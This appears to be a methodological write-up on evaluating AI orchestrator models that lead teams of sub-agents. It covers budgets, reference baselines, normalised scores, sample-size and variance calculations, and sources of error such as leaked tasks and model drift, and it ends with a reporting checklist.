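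A model doesn't always perform best in its native harness. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of seven harnesses and ten models on 274 general tasks. OpenAI's Codex was not the best harness for any of the three GPT-5.6 models, and it was the second worst for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was the best for two of the three on tasks with images and other media, but there were only 26 such tasks.

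### The budget

Unequal budgets can give one orchestrator a lead that has nothing to do with coordination, as they can in comparisons between teams and single agents. Each orchestrator therefore gets $3 of sub-agent work per task at fixed prices, at most ten sub-agents at a time, and 500,000 tokens for its own use. These limits are in the prompt so that the orchestrator can plan for them.

The $3 budget excludes the orchestrator's own tokens. If it included them, an expensive orchestrator would have less left to spend on help than a cheap one, and a price cut by its developer would change its measured skill. Buyers care about the total cost, so the evaluator reports that too.

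The harness also requests a provisional answer once the first dollar is spent. One orchestrator may do better on a small budget and another on a larger one, and testing at a single budget would miss this difference.

### Reference orchestrators

A score of 60% is hard to interpret by itself, because any sensible program might get 58% with the same sub-agents, or 62% might be the highest score possible. Scores from four reference orchestrators provide a scale. These orchestrators use the same pools and sub-agent budget as the models being tested, and the same fixed small model combines the reports in all four.

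| Reference | How it leads the team |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Splits the documents into random batches and sends each to a random sub-agent with a standard brief |
| Fixed script | Sends each company's documents to one sub-agent with a standard brief, and repeats any search that returns an incomplete table |
| Human plan | Follows a split, briefs and checks that an experienced analyst wrote for the task |
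| Best in hindsight | Uses whichever of ten different plans turned out best for the task |

Random assignment shows what the sub-agents achieve with almost no management. The script comparison matters more to a developer, who could write a script in an afternoon and run it almost for free. A model that can't beat the script isn't worth using as an orchestrator for these tasks. The human plan is the easiest standard to explain to outsiders, although a skilled orchestrator could beat it by reacting to what the sub-agents find.

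The hindsight reference can be far too high for the same reason as DecisionBench's ceiling. If each of ten plans has a 60% chance of success and the evaluator runs each one twice per task, the best-scoring plan on each task will average about 99%. The evaluator should run each plan four times, using two of the runs to pick the best plan and the other two to score it. If anything, this makes the reference slightly too low, because two runs won't always identify the best plan.

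With 100 tasks, this takes 4,000 runs, as many as the main test. An evaluator with less money could leave out the hindsight reference and report how far each model scores above the script.

### A normalised score

The references make it possible to express a model's score as a share of the available improvement:

N = (model − script) / (best − script)

All three scores must come from the same tasks and pool. If the script scores 40, the best plan in hindsight 80 and the model 60, then N is 0.5, meaning the model achieved half of what better orchestration could add to the script. N is negative if the model does worse than the script. It can exceed 1 if the model finds a plan that wasn't among the ten or combines the reports better than the fixed model does.

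N is useful for comparing results from pools that differ in strength, but it can mislead. In this invented example, two models lead two pools:

| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Best in hindsight | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Model A | 60 | 72 | 66 |
| Model B | 52 | 76 | 64 |
| Model A, normalised | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Model B, normalised | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

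A has the higher average score, but B has the higher average N. Only 10 points of improvement over the script are possible with pool 2, so B's four-point lead there is a lead of 0.4 in N, while A's eight-point lead with pool 1 is a lead of only 0.2. Both averages are valid. The average score measures how many tasks were completed, and the average N gives equal weight to each pool's room for improvement.

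A small gap between script and best also makes N noisier. With a gap of 10 points, a 3-point error in the model's score changes N by 0.3. The evaluator might decide in advance to report N only where the gap is at least 15 points.

N also depends on how good the script is. If a careless programmer's script scored 20 with pool 1 instead of 40, model A's N would rise from 0.50 to 0.67. The evaluator should publish the script's code and all raw scores, and calculate error margins by resampling the tasks and recomputing all three scores each time.

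### Scoring the result

A program checks the answers, and a task counts as complete only if everything in the answer is right. Partial credit is also worth reporting, but the two measures can give different results. On Yao and colleagues' general tasks, about half of attempts earned at least 80% of the credit, but only about a quarter earned full credit. Choosing the best harness for each model raised the share of perfect results by about 2.6 percentage points on new tasks but hardly changed the average credit.

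The evaluator reports completion, cost, time and permissions separately. A serious violation, such as disclosing private data, can reasonably fail the whole task, as it does in Harness-Bench. How much a minor violation should count, such as giving a sub-agent ten files when it needed six, depends on the user.

Anyone who still wants a single number should check whether the ranking changes under other weights. In the results of Xiong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 ranks third of twelve on the published score. Replacing the management average with its square root, which gives management less weight, moves it to fifth, and scoring completion alone moves it to sixth. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rank first and second in all three versions.

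### How many tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas needed to choose the number of tasks. If an orchestrator completes about half of them, the variance of a single result (0 or 1) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Two orchestrators tend to find the same tasks easy, so their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference on one task is

0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25

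and the standard error of the average difference over *n* tasks is 0.5/√n.

The correlation is a plausible assumption, but the pilot should check it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a difference is usually about as large as that of one model's score, which is what a correlation of 0.5 gives. Wang's data come from models and agents that mostly work alone, so the correlation could be different for teams.

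To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

tasks, which is why the design has 800. If the two orchestrators had different tasks, the correlation would be lost and each would need 1,568.

| Tasks | 95% margin on the difference | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (one SwarmBench task) | 14 points | 20 points |
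| 200 (one pool in this design) | 7 points | 10 points |
| 258 (ClawArena-Team's rounds) | 6 points | 9 points |
| 800 (the whole design) | 3.5 points | 5 points |

The margin for ClawArena-Team is too small, because its 258 rounds come from 41 scenarios, about six in each. An orchestrator that misunderstands a scenario may fail several of its rounds. If the differences within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2, and the margin rises from 6 to nearly 9 points. Claude Fable 5's completion rate was 4.6 points higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash's, which is within either margin, and 17.8 points higher than Gemma 4 31B's, which is far outside both. The design here avoids most of this problem by giving every task its own archive.

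Comparing several orchestrators raises the risk of finding a difference that isn't real. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair showed a statistically significant difference. Five orchestrators make ten pairs, and detecting a 5-point difference in any pair would take about 1,330 tasks with a strict correction for multiple comparisons. This evaluator chose to compare A with B in advance, so that comparison needs only 800 tasks and no correction, while the other nine pairs are corrected. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that corrects for all the pairs and calculates how many tasks a test needs.

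### Repeated runs

The same orchestrator can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their coding agents ten times on 500 tasks, and each agent's highest and lowest overall scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart.

Setting the models' temperature (the randomness with which they choose words) to zero is not a solution, because the scores still varied. DeepSWE-preview's average in the minimal harness also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, so the evaluator would be measuring a different and worse agent.

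Running each task several times does reduce the noise, but new tasks reduce it more. Suppose that 0.10 of the variance of 0.25 comes from some tasks suiting one orchestrator better than the other, and 0.15 from luck in individual runs. With *K* runs per task, the number of tasks needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 + 0.15/K) / 0.05²

| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Runs per orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
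| 1 | 784 | 784 |
| 2 | 549 | 1,098 |
| 5 | 408 | 2,040 |

If experts have to write every task by hand, repeating runs may be cheaper than adding tasks. Here a program writes the tasks, so it is better to run each one once. The evaluator still repeats 100 of the tasks five times, which is necessary to tell how much of the variation is luck.

### Variance shares, and why one pool is not enough

The additive model divides the variation in scores by source. The shares below are invented, but they are consistent with the correlation of 0.5 and the split between tasks and luck used above.

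| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Some tasks are harder | 35% |
| Some pools are stronger | 15% |
| Some orchestrators are better | 10% |
| Some orchestrators suit some pools | 5% |
| Some orchestrators suit some tasks | 14% |
| Luck in a single run | 21% |

The first two sources cancel out of the ranking. Adapting the formula of Hardy and colleagues to pools, with *p* pools and *n* tasks divided among them, the reliability of the ranking is

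R = σ²_orch / (σ²_orch + σ²_orch×pool / p + (σ²_orch×task + σ²_luck) / n)

With one pool of sub-agents and 800 tasks, R is 10 / (10 + 5 + 35/800) = 0.66. Ten times as many tasks would raise R only to 0.67, because more tasks with the same pool don't show how the orchestrators would do with other sub-agents. Dividing the original 800 tasks among four pools raises R to 0.89 with no extra runs.

Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern with harnesses. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.

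The invented shares make the four pools look more informative than they would be. Each pool has 200 tasks, so A's lead over B in one pool has a 95% margin of error of 7 points, and the difference in that lead between two pools has a margin of almost 10. The design would reveal a complete reversal between weak and strong sub-agents, but it could easily miss a moderate change. The evaluator also picked the four pools by hand, so they are not a random sample of all possible pools.

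With only five orchestrators, the estimated shares will be rough too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used a similarly small group of models to estimate the reliability of a safety ranking and got 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, which rules out very little. The evaluator should publish intervals for the estimated shares and base the main conclusion on the difference between A and B.

### What could still go wrong

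**Leaked tasks.** A developer may train on the tasks, deliberately or by accident. The US standards agency started an evaluation program in July 2026 with datasets that developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But outsiders can't check secret tasks. As a compromise, the evaluator can generate tasks with a program, publish the program and 100 sample archives, and release the 800 test archives after the results. The harness can also leak answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a report that one of τ-bench's official agents loads examples that overlap with the benchmark's test tasks.

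A language model can judge things a program can't, such as whether a brief is clear, but the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions add errors that ordinary margins of error leave out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Grading more runs with the same judge doesn't reduce these errors, because the judge repeats them. The evaluator should use several judges and several versions of the instructions, and should keep the judged scores out of the main result.

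**Models that change during the study.** The sub-agents are stored files, but the orchestrators run on their developers' servers, and a developer can update one without notice. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) fixed the list of models and prices for *DecisionBench* on April 29, 2026, and warn that the absolute numbers would shift with another date. But recording the date doesn't reveal an unannounced change. The evaluator can run the orchestrators in random order so that a change doesn't coincide with one pool or task type. Repeating the same 50 tasks every week can help detect changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a useful control for this kind of check by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, which shows how much difference to expect from chance.

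**Fallback after refusals.** A harness may pass blocked requests to another model, as ClawArena-Team's did for Claude Fable 5. Banning fallbacks would make the test unrealistic, because customers get them too. The evaluator can report one score with the fallback and another that counts every affected task as a failure. If both scores give the same ranking, the refusals don't matter much.

**Tuning to a known pool.** Once developers know which sub-agents the test uses, they can train an orchestrator specifically to lead them. The two unreleased models make this harder in the first year. In later years, the evaluator should replace at least one pool and keep the new one secret until developers have submitted their models. An orchestrator that does much better with the old pools than with the new one was probably tuned to the old ones.

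### A reporting checklist

A report on orchestrator quality should include:

- the claim, the main comparison and the smallest difference of interest, with the date on which the evaluator fixed them
- the exact versions of all models, and the code of the harness and the reference script
- the orchestrator's tools, and its score without sub-agents
- the results for each pool, including at least one that the developers couldn't have trained with
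- the limits on money, tokens and time, and how much each orchestrator used, with the sub-agents' share
- the raw scores of the reference orchestrators next to any normalised score
- completion, cost, time and permissions as separate results, and the ranking under other weights if there is a combined score
- the number of tasks, groups of related tasks and runs, with 95% margins for the differences between orchestrators
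- every refusal, fallback, crash and excluded task
- the records of all runs, so that others can recalculate the results
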